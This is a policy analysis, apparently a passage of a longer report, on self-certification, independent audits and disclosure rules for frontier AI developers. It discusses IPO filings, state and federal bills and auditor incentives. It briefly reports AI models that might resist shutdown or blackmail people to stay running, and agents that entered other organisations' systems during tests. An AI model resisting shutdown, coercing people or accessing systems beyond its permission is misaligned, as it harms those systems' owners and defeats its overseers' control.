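Let *G* be what a developer gains from a clean compliance statement, *a* the cost of preparing one, and *L* everything it loses if the authorities find the statement false. A careless developer has a chance *p* of being caught. A careful one has a smaller chance *e* of suffering the same loss for an honest mistake. Only the careful developer signs when

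*a* + *eL* < *G* < *a* + *pL*.

Suppose *G* is $20 million, *a* is $1 million, *p* is 10% and *e* is 2%. Then only the careful developer will sign if *L* is between $190 million and $950 million. Both will sign if *L* is below that range, so readers learn nothing from the signature, and neither will sign if *L* is above it.

Lawmakers can widen this range at both ends. Inspections that doubled the chance of catching a careless developer would reduce its lower end to $95 million. A good-faith exception that cut the careful developer's risk to 0.2% would raise its upper end to $9.5 billion. If the law requires every developer to file a statement, the same reasoning applies to the choice between a clean statement and one that lists exceptions.

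The state fines are far too small to reach this range, so lost customers, lawsuits and ruined careers would have to make up nearly all of *L*. How much a developer could lose in those ways depends on who owns it, who controls it and what else it sells.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Until 2026, the leading developers that sold little besides AI were private. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, went public in June and raised $75 billion. Anthropic followed on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

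A listed company must file the quarterly certificates and prompt reports of significant events described earlier. Before it lists, its top executives and most of its directors must also sign the registration statement, which contains the prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material falsehood in that statement without proving intent. The individuals who signed have a defence if they investigated reasonably and believed what they signed, much like a British bank manager who took reasonable steps, but the company does not. Newly listed companies get extra time before management must assess internal controls, so Anthropic probably won't have to publish its first assessment until early 2028, with the annual report for 2027.

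Shareholders can also enforce some safety claims that the state AI laws leave to an attorney general. If a listed developer falsely said it had tested a model, and its share price fell when the truth came out, investors who had bought shares in the meantime could sue. Strauss and colleagues cite 14 American class actions in 2024 over allegedly misleading statements to investors about AI, up from seven in 2023. But any damages would go to investors, not to the people the untested model had put at risk.

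The prospectuses contained new information for the public. SpaceX disclosed that it expected hundreds of millions of dollars in legal costs from matters such as deepfake images and data privacy at xAI (TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions*). Anthropic warned that its models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). These warnings are more specific than the boilerplate about AI that Strauss and colleagues found in other companies' annual reports. But a warning about what may happen mainly protects a company against later lawsuits, and it doesn't show whether the company tested the final version of its latest model.

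Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that the prospectus treats harms to society as possible costs to Anthropic. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would describe how the company's products could harm everyone else, who checks the AI, and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it. He would base it partly on a register of AI harms that he compiled. He is right about the gap in the prospectus, although several of his examples, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm that flagged innocent people, have no evident connection with Anthropic.

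The gap between investors' interests and the public's is widest for the worst outcomes. Anthropic told investors that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $1.1 trillion caused $3 trillion of harm, other people would bear at least $1.9 trillion of it. Even perfectly informed investors would therefore want less caution than the public does.

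Strauss and colleagues expect disclosure to discipline companies by making capital cheaper for those that manage AI well. Anthropic's stock market debut shows little sign of this so far. After publishing its warnings, the company sold its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and they began trading at $111.50. Perhaps investors already knew the risks, or saw the company's reputation for safety as an asset.

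Anthropic also has about $895 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The $69.8 billion due within a year is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. Its $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments removes any immediate danger, but the company needs to keep growing. If postponing a model for six weeks reduced its revenue over that time by 5%, Anthropic would lose about $390 million, or 130 times the largest state fine.

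Employees' shares may affect what they report. After an IPO, most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days before they can sell all their shares, and the founders up to a year, so bad news in that period costs them money. Insider-trading law also forbids them to sell while they know undisclosed information that would move the share price. A manager who learns of a serious safety failure shortly before she can sell therefore has a reason to persuade herself that it is not material.

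### Which devices would bind which developers

| Developer | Stock market, December 2026 | Control | AI's place in the business | Device that would bind most | Device that would add least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Listed | Two founders hold just over half the votes | Small beside advertising | Safety register | Any channel that depends on materiality to investors |
| Meta | Listed | Chief executive holds about 61% of votes | Small beside advertising | Compliance statement signed by the chief executive | Accountable officer below him |
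| SpaceX (xAI) | Listed since June | Chief executive held 85.1% of votes before listing | About a sixth of revenue | Safety register with fixed deadlines | Accountable officer below him |
| Anthropic | Listed since November | Seven founders share 50.1% of votes; a trust elects most directors | Nearly everything | Compliance statement | Accountable officer, since it has one |
| OpenAI | Private | A foundation appoints the directors | Nearly everything | Safety register and accountable officer | None; it has no listed-company duties yet |
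| DeepSeek (China) | Private | Founder | Nearly everything | Statement before release, if tied to market access | Accountable officer |

Alphabet's revenue exceeded $400 billion in 2025, so hardly any safety finding would be material to its investors. A separate safety register would therefore add more at Alphabet than at other developers. The company has certified its accounts for two decades and could extend the procedure to safety tests fairly easily. But its chief executive has little direct involvement in those tests, so an officer inside Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, should also sign the certification.

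At Meta and SpaceX, the main problem is that nobody can overrule the chief executive. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Elon Musk as chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and explains that he will be able to elect the whole board. The company also planned to use Nasdaq's exemptions for companies with a controlling shareholder, which do not need a majority of independent directors. A safety officer at xAI who took an objection to the board would be taking it to Musk and people he had chosen.

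A compliance statement is more useful if the founder signs it than if a subordinate does. Shareholders can't dismiss Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, and an ordinary fine would hardly affect either of them, so the penalty for a false statement would have to take away something they couldn't easily replace, such as the right to run a listed company. A register with fixed deadlines would also help prevent delays like xAI's in publishing the model card for Grok 4. Investors should learn more about AI from SpaceX's filings than from Alphabet's. According to Nepal Samaj's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control*, the AI division brought in $818 million of SpaceX's $4.69 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

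Anthropic's founders vote as a group. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he regards the trust as a good governance body but not a safety body. If fewer than three founders remain in the voting group for 90 days, their special share disappears after a 450-day transition. Jared Kaplan, who took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, is one of the founders, so he has far more power than most safety officers would have and a very large financial interest in the releases he approves. At Anthropic, a compliance statement would add more than another rule about the officer would, because the company's policies contain specific promises that someone could check.

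OpenAI's foundation appoints the directors of the business, but nearly the same people sat on both boards when the company adopted this structure in October 2025. The company also promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that, in safety decisions, its directors would put its mission before shareholders' interests. These promises give the two states leverage over OpenAI that they lack over most rivals, but outsiders cannot learn from them who is responsible for a missed test.

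OpenAI and Anthropic are public-benefit corporations, which must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and they normally need 2% of the shares, which would be about $22 billion at Anthropic's offer price. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough, so Anthropic's listing has made such a lawsuit much more feasible. Delaware also requires a report on the public benefit at least every two years. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic must report on the people its conduct affects, but that its disclosures so far describe its efforts more than the results.

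DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models and can't recall them, so a yearly compliance statement would often arrive too late. A statement before release would be more useful, but a company with few assets or managers in the United States can ignore a fine, and its officer can avoid American courts by staying abroad. Controlling access to the market is more effective, as New York does with its registration requirement and the EU does by requiring many foreign developers to appoint a representative inside the EU. Neither rule can stop people from using copies they already have. US regulators can more easily reach American cloud companies that host the models, but those companies know much less about how the developer tested the models.

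### What the companies ask for

OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law on 2 June 2026, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines clause by clause. Under the proposal, Congress would turn the common parts of the three state laws into a national framework that overrides state rules on the same risks. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. The center could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The proposal also rejects blanket immunity from liability for severe harms.

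A federal law copied from the state laws would not require any executive to sign a safety disclosure unless Congress added that duty. Khan considers published frameworks and transparency reports the part of the proposal that Congress could adopt soonest. But as the proposal is drafted, the developer would write both the framework and the report and decide what to redact. Khan would add standard contents, a timetable, an official place to file, a full confidential version, and someone to settle disputes over redactions. These additions would make up most of a disclosure channel. Khan worries more that Congress could preempt the state laws before the federal body had methods to replace them.

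Anthropic published its own framework eight days later, together with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company asked for tests modelled on aviation regulation and for a government power to block or reverse the release of models that fail them. The framework also includes the accountable officer and annual certification described earlier. It is the most demanding of the companies' proposals and the only one to include two of the three devices.

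In July, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body for AI. Such a body could supply the outside criteria that signed safety statements lack, but its value would depend on whether developers controlled it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident at any developer could damage the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Developers therefore share an interest in preventing incidents, but also in keeping quiet about the less visible ones.

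Meta and xAI have resisted disclosure rules more often. Meta refused to sign the European code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, and in December 2025 it sued California over a separate law that requires developers to describe their training data. Both companies joined the voluntary White House accord of September 2026.

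A company's policy proposals are also evidence of its sincerity, but most are weak evidence, because the company gives up little by supporting duties it already meets or laws that Congress is unlikely to pass. For example, Anthropic already has a responsible officer, and OpenAI already publishes transparency reports. Anthropic's request that the government be able to stop its releases is better evidence, because such a power could cost it billions of dollars, although it has cost Anthropic nothing so far.

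### Promises and conduct

Anthropic removed the commitment to pause development from its scaling policy in February 2026. The company was open about the change, and none of the three devices would have prevented it, because they can show whether a company kept its commitments but can't stop it from withdrawing them. A register would have recorded the date and the deleted words. The accountable officer would have carried out the new policy as faithfully as the old one, and a compliance statement could have been true both before and after the change.

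Anthropic argues in its defence that a developer that stops alone may lose customers to less careful rivals without making anyone safer. In its prospectus, it warns investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The argument is sound but incomplete, and it is also convenient, since any competitor could use it to justify going ahead.

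When Anthropic went public in November, Amodei promised to pace training and release, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and not to give in to business pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The filing, as thezvi reads it, commits Anthropic to accept outside evaluators on its premises but not to slow down unless the rest of the industry does. These positions are compatible if Amodei meant only that Anthropic would delay a particular model until it was satisfied. But nobody could check that promise, because he did not say how much confidence would be enough. A signatory could vouch for it only if the company first specified which tests a model must take and what results it must achieve.

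OpenAI's reasons for delaying its listing are equally hard to check. In September *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026) reported that the company was prioritizing safety, and *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". By December OpenAI had cut the amount it hoped to raise privately from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors had shown less interest than it expected. Investors may have lost interest only after the decision, so this doesn't prove that safety was a pretext. But OpenAI could have made the same announcement whether it was worried about its models or its share price.

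### Why candid developers look worse

Anthropic devoted 93 pages of its prospectus to risks and SpaceX devoted 38, according to Boston 25 News. The difference may only reflect fuller disclosure by Anthropic, not greater danger. Chakravorti credits Anthropic with "unusual zeal" in warning investors, while thezvi thinks it played the danger down considerably. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Accounting research on companies that admitted weak controls partly supports this fear.

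Counts of incidents are even more misleading. Suppose one developer has 10 serious lapses in a year and its monitoring catches 90% of them, while another has 40 and catches 10%. If both report everything they find, the first reports nine lapses and the second four. The safer developer appears to have more than twice as many lapses, and the easiest way for it to improve its record is to monitor less.

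Standard forms can help if they cover detection as well as incidents, but forms that covered only the number of incidents would do more harm than good. A developer could report how many tests it was due to run, how many hours its AI agents ran without supervision, and what share of their logs someone had examined. It could also test its monitoring by planting harmless lapses and counting how many its staff found. If the first developer found 18 of 20 planted lapses and the second found two, readers could estimate the true totals by dividing the first developer's nine reported lapses by 0.9 and the second's four by 0.1, which gives 10 and 40. These estimates would be rough, because real lapses may be harder to find than planted ones, but they would put the two companies in the right order.

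Credit for self-reporting reduces the fine a regulator would otherwise impose. American aviation has used it since the 1970s. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA, but not for accidents or crimes. An AI regulator could make a similar offer to developers, but it could not make customers or journalists equally forgiving. The offer would therefore work best for minor lapses that the regulator could keep confidential for a time.

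Equal duties would help more, because a developer could no longer gain an advantage by staying silent. If every developer must file the same list of tests, leaving a line blank is a violation, and readers can treat silence as bad news, as in Grossman's and Milgrom's theory. Equal duties would also weaken the argument that a careful company would lose out by acting alone. But a developer that searches less thoroughly for problems will still have fewer to report, so the duties would have to include a minimum level of monitoring, and inspectors would have to check that developers carried it out.

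### Do compliance costs favour the largest firms?

A duty that costs every company the same amount takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest. If preparing a compliance statement cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer that had just reached the $500 million threshold, less than 0.01% for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate, and slightly more than 0.001% for Alphabet. The extra cost would probably also be lower for listed companies, because they already have lawyers, auditors and sub-certification procedures.

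Even 1% of revenue is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and seems unlikely to determine whether anyone enters the market. Delay could matter more, because a start-up with one product may run out of money if a required evaluation holds it up for three months, while Google can rely on its advertising revenue. Khan compares OpenAI's proposed audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier, and notes that the proposal does not specify the threshold or who pays. Large developers that ask for strict rules may sincerely want safety and still benefit from the burden those rules place on start-ups.

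Proposals and laws usually exempt small companies. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have exempted them based on revenue or research spending, and the state laws use a revenue threshold. But a model's danger does not depend on its developer's sales, and a small company that releases its model's weights may create a risk that nobody can reverse. An exemption based on revenue alone also lets a company with $499 million in revenue avoid nearly all the duties, then face them all at once when it crosses the threshold.

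Lawmakers could instead sort the duties by cost. A small developer that had kept proper records could list the tests it ran, file the list on a register and have its chief executive sign it at little cost, so those duties could apply to everyone who trains a model above the computing threshold. The expensive duties, such as paying for outside examinations, could begin at a higher revenue and increase in steps. The state could also pay for the evaluation of a start-up's first frontier model and guarantee a quick answer, so that the company would still be tested but would lose less by waiting.

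## Self-certification and independent audit

In self-certification, a developer signs a statement that it has complied, whereas an independent auditor examines the developer's evidence and reaches a separate conclusion. Audits cost more because someone other than the developer has to gather and judge the evidence.

Auditing also differs from the outside testing that many developers already commission before a launch, because an auditor examines the company rather than the model. An auditor might ask, for example, whether the model the testers received was the one that later went on sale.

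### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state AI law to require an independent audit, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, if that is later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the audit has five steps:

1. The developer hires an auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
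2. The developer gives the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses the internal controls. The report must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.
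4. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

The audit covers only the section of the Act that deals with frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The law firm Cooley describes it as an audit of compliance with the whole Act, but the duties to report incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. A developer that reported a critical safety incident a month late could still receive a clean audit report.

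The state may also see less than the auditor did. The Act gives officials access to the report "with redactions", which the developer makes. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps by subpoena. The Act also sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first reports might not appear until well into 2028 or later.

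No executive has to sign anything. The only person who would sign for the developer's compliance is an outside auditor who arrived after the events. Managers might still have to sign something indirectly, because the Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Auditors of American company accounts normally obtain a signed letter in which managers confirm that they have handed over all the relevant records and disclosed the violations they know of. If managers refuse to sign, the auditor ordinarily can't give a clean opinion. An auditor who followed this practice at an AI developer would ask for a similar letter, but it would probably stay in the auditor's files.

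### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a more ambitious bill in Congress in July 2026. It went to committee and binds nobody unless Congress passes it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and classify developers by AI development spending as well as revenue. The "large" class starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending over three years, and the "very large" class at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A start-up that spends heavily but sells little would come under the bill sooner than under the state laws.

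Large developers would have to register, naming their owners and three contact persons, or pay $10,000 a day. They would also need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois, with two improvements. The auditor could examine staff and computer systems as well as documents, and the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks auditors use to judge developers.

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary has licensed. An auditor would check whether the company followed its framework, while the verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months, and each report would start a timetable:

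- On the first day, the verifier sends the report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over the findings first.
- Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
- Within seven more days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- By day 30, the developer sends the government its own report, including that opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the verifier's report.

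If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

The developer's report on day 30 is the closest thing to a compliance statement in the bill's rules on disclosure, audit and verification. A material misrepresentation in it could cost $1 million a day. Those rules do not require any officer of the developer to sign the report, and registration does not require an officer's attestation either. The verifier's lead partner, however, must certify that the verifier's own report is accurate and complete.

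The bill would also weaken the law on what companies say about themselves. Its general ban on false statements covers only statements in transparency reports that the developer knows to be inaccurate. The state laws also cover careless statements and claims about compliance with a framework, wherever the company makes them. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill's preemption clause targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois. General consumer law would still apply, but a developer in the lower class that carelessly published a false compliance statement might face no penalty under any AI-specific law.

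### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of controls, whose wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that prevent them from hacking into systems or accessing them in unintended ways;
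- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives the internal and external reports.

The companies agreed on a timetable with officials on 3 December, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

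The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor hired this early can point out that a proposed standard would be impossible to check. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later be judging its own advice.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it creates no legal duty or penalty, names no supervising agency, and sets no detailed standards for what auditors must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government appoints no common auditor. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government, and none requires an executive to sign anything. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended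 the meeting without signing.

The fourth layer also depends on who controls the board, so it would have little effect at SpaceX, where Elon Musk can elect all the directors.

The accord could still matter in court. If a company falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, an attorney general could use consumer law against it. The accord might also lead to binding rules, since it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a federal task force created on 4 October must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027.

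| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | FRONTIER Act, verifier | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; begins in 2028 | Bill | Bill | Voluntary |
| What the outsider judges | Substantial compliance with the Act's disclosure section, including the framework | Substantial compliance with the framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Whether controls work as intended |
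| Who selects the outsider | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed bodies | Developer |
| Who sees the findings | State and public, with redactions | Government and public, with redactions | Government in full; public with redactions | Board committee |
| Who signs | Lead auditor | Lead auditor | Verifier's lead partner | Nobody specified |
| Maximum penalty for having no outsider | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million a day | $1 million a day | None |

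### How much an auditor can establish

Two audits with the same name can differ greatly in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole organisation, including its security and how it makes safety decisions. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

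The paper recommends Level 1, which describes the best of current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI generally, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so no audit in the next few years could rule out deception by a determined developer. Neither the accord nor the Illinois Act requires a particular level. An Illinois auditor who read only the documents the company provided would be near the bottom of the scale, while one who insisted on original logs and staff interviews might reach Level 2.

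Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, make a narrower proposal, in which an outside reviewer would assess only whether a developer follows its own framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but also to create security risks, costs and possible damage to the company's reputation. They describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, so that a company could begin with a modest review. Such a review would detect that a developer had skipped a test required by its framework, but would not show whether the framework required the right tests.

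Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both, and to choose their own measures instead of merely confirming those the company picked. This protects better against a weak framework, but it gives the auditor far more discretion, and a developer that received a bad report could complain that it had broken no rule.

### Cost and speed

Supporters of self-certification argue that it is quicker and cheaper, and its direct cost is indeed lower. The US defence department is moving many of its contractors from self-assessment to outside assessment of their cybersecurity. It estimated that a larger company at Level 2 would spend about $49,000 over three years if it assessed itself and about $118,000 if it hired assessors, excluding the cost of the safeguards. A frontier audit would cost far more because few people can do the work, but the largest developers could easily afford it.

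Speed is a stronger argument for self-certification. If an audit takes ten weeks and a developer releases a new model every six, the audit report on each model will appear after its successor is on sale, whereas an executive can sign a compliance statement on the morning of the release. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, reviewing major releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitoring fast-changing systems automatically. They also want audit conclusions to lapse once their main assumptions stop being true. Until auditors can work this way, of the two, only a signed statement can cover every model on time.

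A shortage of auditors could cause further delay. The FRONTIER Act appears to allow for one. The duty to hire a verifier would begin only a year after the government had licensed a verifier with capacity for a client, and the Government Accountability Office would have to report on the market every year. A law that required audits before enough competent firms existed would encourage less competent firms to enter the market.

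Self-certification also saves less than it seems to, because a developer that checks its records properly before signing has already done much of the work an auditor would need.

### The standard behind the audit

An audit measures a company against a standard, so a poor standard limits what even an excellent auditor can conclude. In the earlier example, the developer Calder replaced a required biology test with a promise to conduct "evaluations appropriate to the risks". If Calder tested only an early version of a model, an Illinois auditor could still find that it had substantially complied with its framework, and the published report would make the weak promise look better than before.

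The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks would reduce this problem. The verifier's standard is less reassuring, because it would accept safeguards that ensured a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $100 billion of benefits a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a million deaths. If regulators value each life at $10 million, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, and the model passes. The expected loss would equal the benefits only if the chance rose to 1 in 100. The bill requires verifiers to consider probability and magnitude, but neither its definition nor its rules for verifiers limit the risk that large benefits can justify.

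An audit against weak standards can still be useful, because the auditor establishes facts that may matter even if the verdict does not. The Illinois report must describe material deviations and assess whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real power. Outside experts could read that Calder's safety head had no say over release dates and draw their own conclusions, provided the company did not redact the passage.

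### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on company-paid auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. Independent checks found that 59% did.

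For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A model's hidden abilities are harder to measure again than pollution, so it would be harder to catch an auditor who went easy on an AI developer.

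In a case closer to AI, Facebook's 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required the company to pay for outside assessments of its privacy programme. The assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, reported that the controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned in December 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data from a researcher. The assessment gave no warning of this, but that doesn't prove the assessor was lenient, because Facebook may not have told it.

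Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result addresses only the crudest form of pressure. An auditor that expects to earn $3 million a year from a developer for ten years could lose $30 million if a harsh report prompts the developer to hire someone else. The Act does not stop the developer from changing auditors every year. It also does not expressly forbid an auditor from selling the developer other services, although a court might treat a large consulting contract as a financial interest.

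Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections. That gives it a good reason to be strict. But the bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, allowing only claims for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Some protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to become a verifier. With most lawsuits ruled out, the main threat to a verifier is losing its licence, and the Under Secretary might be reluctant to revoke one if only three licensed verifiers existed.

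Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the regulator that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act set up. That regulator's inspections show why auditors need checking. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the company audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024, although they chose some of those audits because they were riskier.

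The Gujarat results support going further and having the state choose the auditor. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, and it could collect the audit fee in the same way. With few developers and few competent auditors, Illinois could not make the selection very random, but a developer still could not dismiss an auditor for an unfavorable report.

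Some critics of self-certification would profit from independent audits. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wrote about a "giant loophole" in the White House accord and the question of who audits the auditors. Cooley, which emphasises how hard AI audits will be, advertises its experience in guiding clients through them. *Frontier AI Auditing* has many contributors, including people from UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, and the AI Underwriting Company. Their interests do not make them wrong, and Desai's question is fair, since the accord does not require anyone to approve the auditors. Developers have the opposite interest, because signing a statement that nobody checks demands less of them than an audit would.

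### What a signed statement gives an auditor

Without a signed statement from management, an auditor has to work out what the developer is claiming before testing whether it is true. The developer can dispute each step, for example by arguing that a test was never required or that testing an earlier version of the model was enough. A signed statement establishes what the developer is claiming before the audit begins, which is one reason section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has both management and the auditor assess a company's financial controls.

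Calder's clean statement claimed that it had completed all 18 required evaluations on the final versions of its models before release, and an annex listed the dates and versions. An auditor could test that claim in the following way:

1. Start from the records of which models customers could use, and check that every one appears in the annex. Starting from the annex would miss a model that Calder had left out.
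2. Compare a digital fingerprint of each tested model with that of the released model. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprints for Model B would not match.
3. Compare the dates in the original test logs with the release date.
4. Rerun some of the evaluations to see whether the reported results hold up.
5. Read the sub-certifications and internal complaints for evidence that contradicts the statement, such as the team leader's report of 20 August.

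The second step alone would prove the statement false. If Calder had signed nothing, the same auditor might have found that 17 of 18 evaluations amounted to substantial compliance.

An auditor should check every required evaluation and sample only the logs. If one of the 18 evaluations is faulty, an auditor who picks six at random has only a one-in-three chance of picking it. Sampling works better for long records with many errors. If 5% of the entries in a very long log are false, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false entry.

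A statement can mislead an auditor too. If Calder certifies 18 biological and cyber evaluations, the auditor may spend all the available time on those and never ask why nobody tested whether the model could deceive its supervisors. The auditor needs the power to investigate and report on what the statement leaves out.

Audits also make signatures more informative, because a false one is more likely to be caught. In the earlier signalling example, an audit that raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50% would cut the loss needed to deter a careless developer from $190 million to $38 million. A good audit would also protect the careful developer by finding honest mistakes before they reached a court.

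Developers' lawyers may see combining self-certification with an independent audit as a danger. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to review how legal privilege applies to the audit. A developer that took this advice too far could give its auditor polished summaries and keep frank discussions for its lawyers. Requiring signatories to state that the auditor had received all the original test records, including those of failed and abandoned tests, would make that harder, because withholding any record would make their statement false.

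## The three devices tested on incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google learned that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. Earlier in the year, a watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaching its own framework by releasing a model. Documents and press reports show roughly when each company knew and whom it told. No law required an executive to sign a statement about these events, and no public record shows that one did.

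### When each company knew, and whom it told

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

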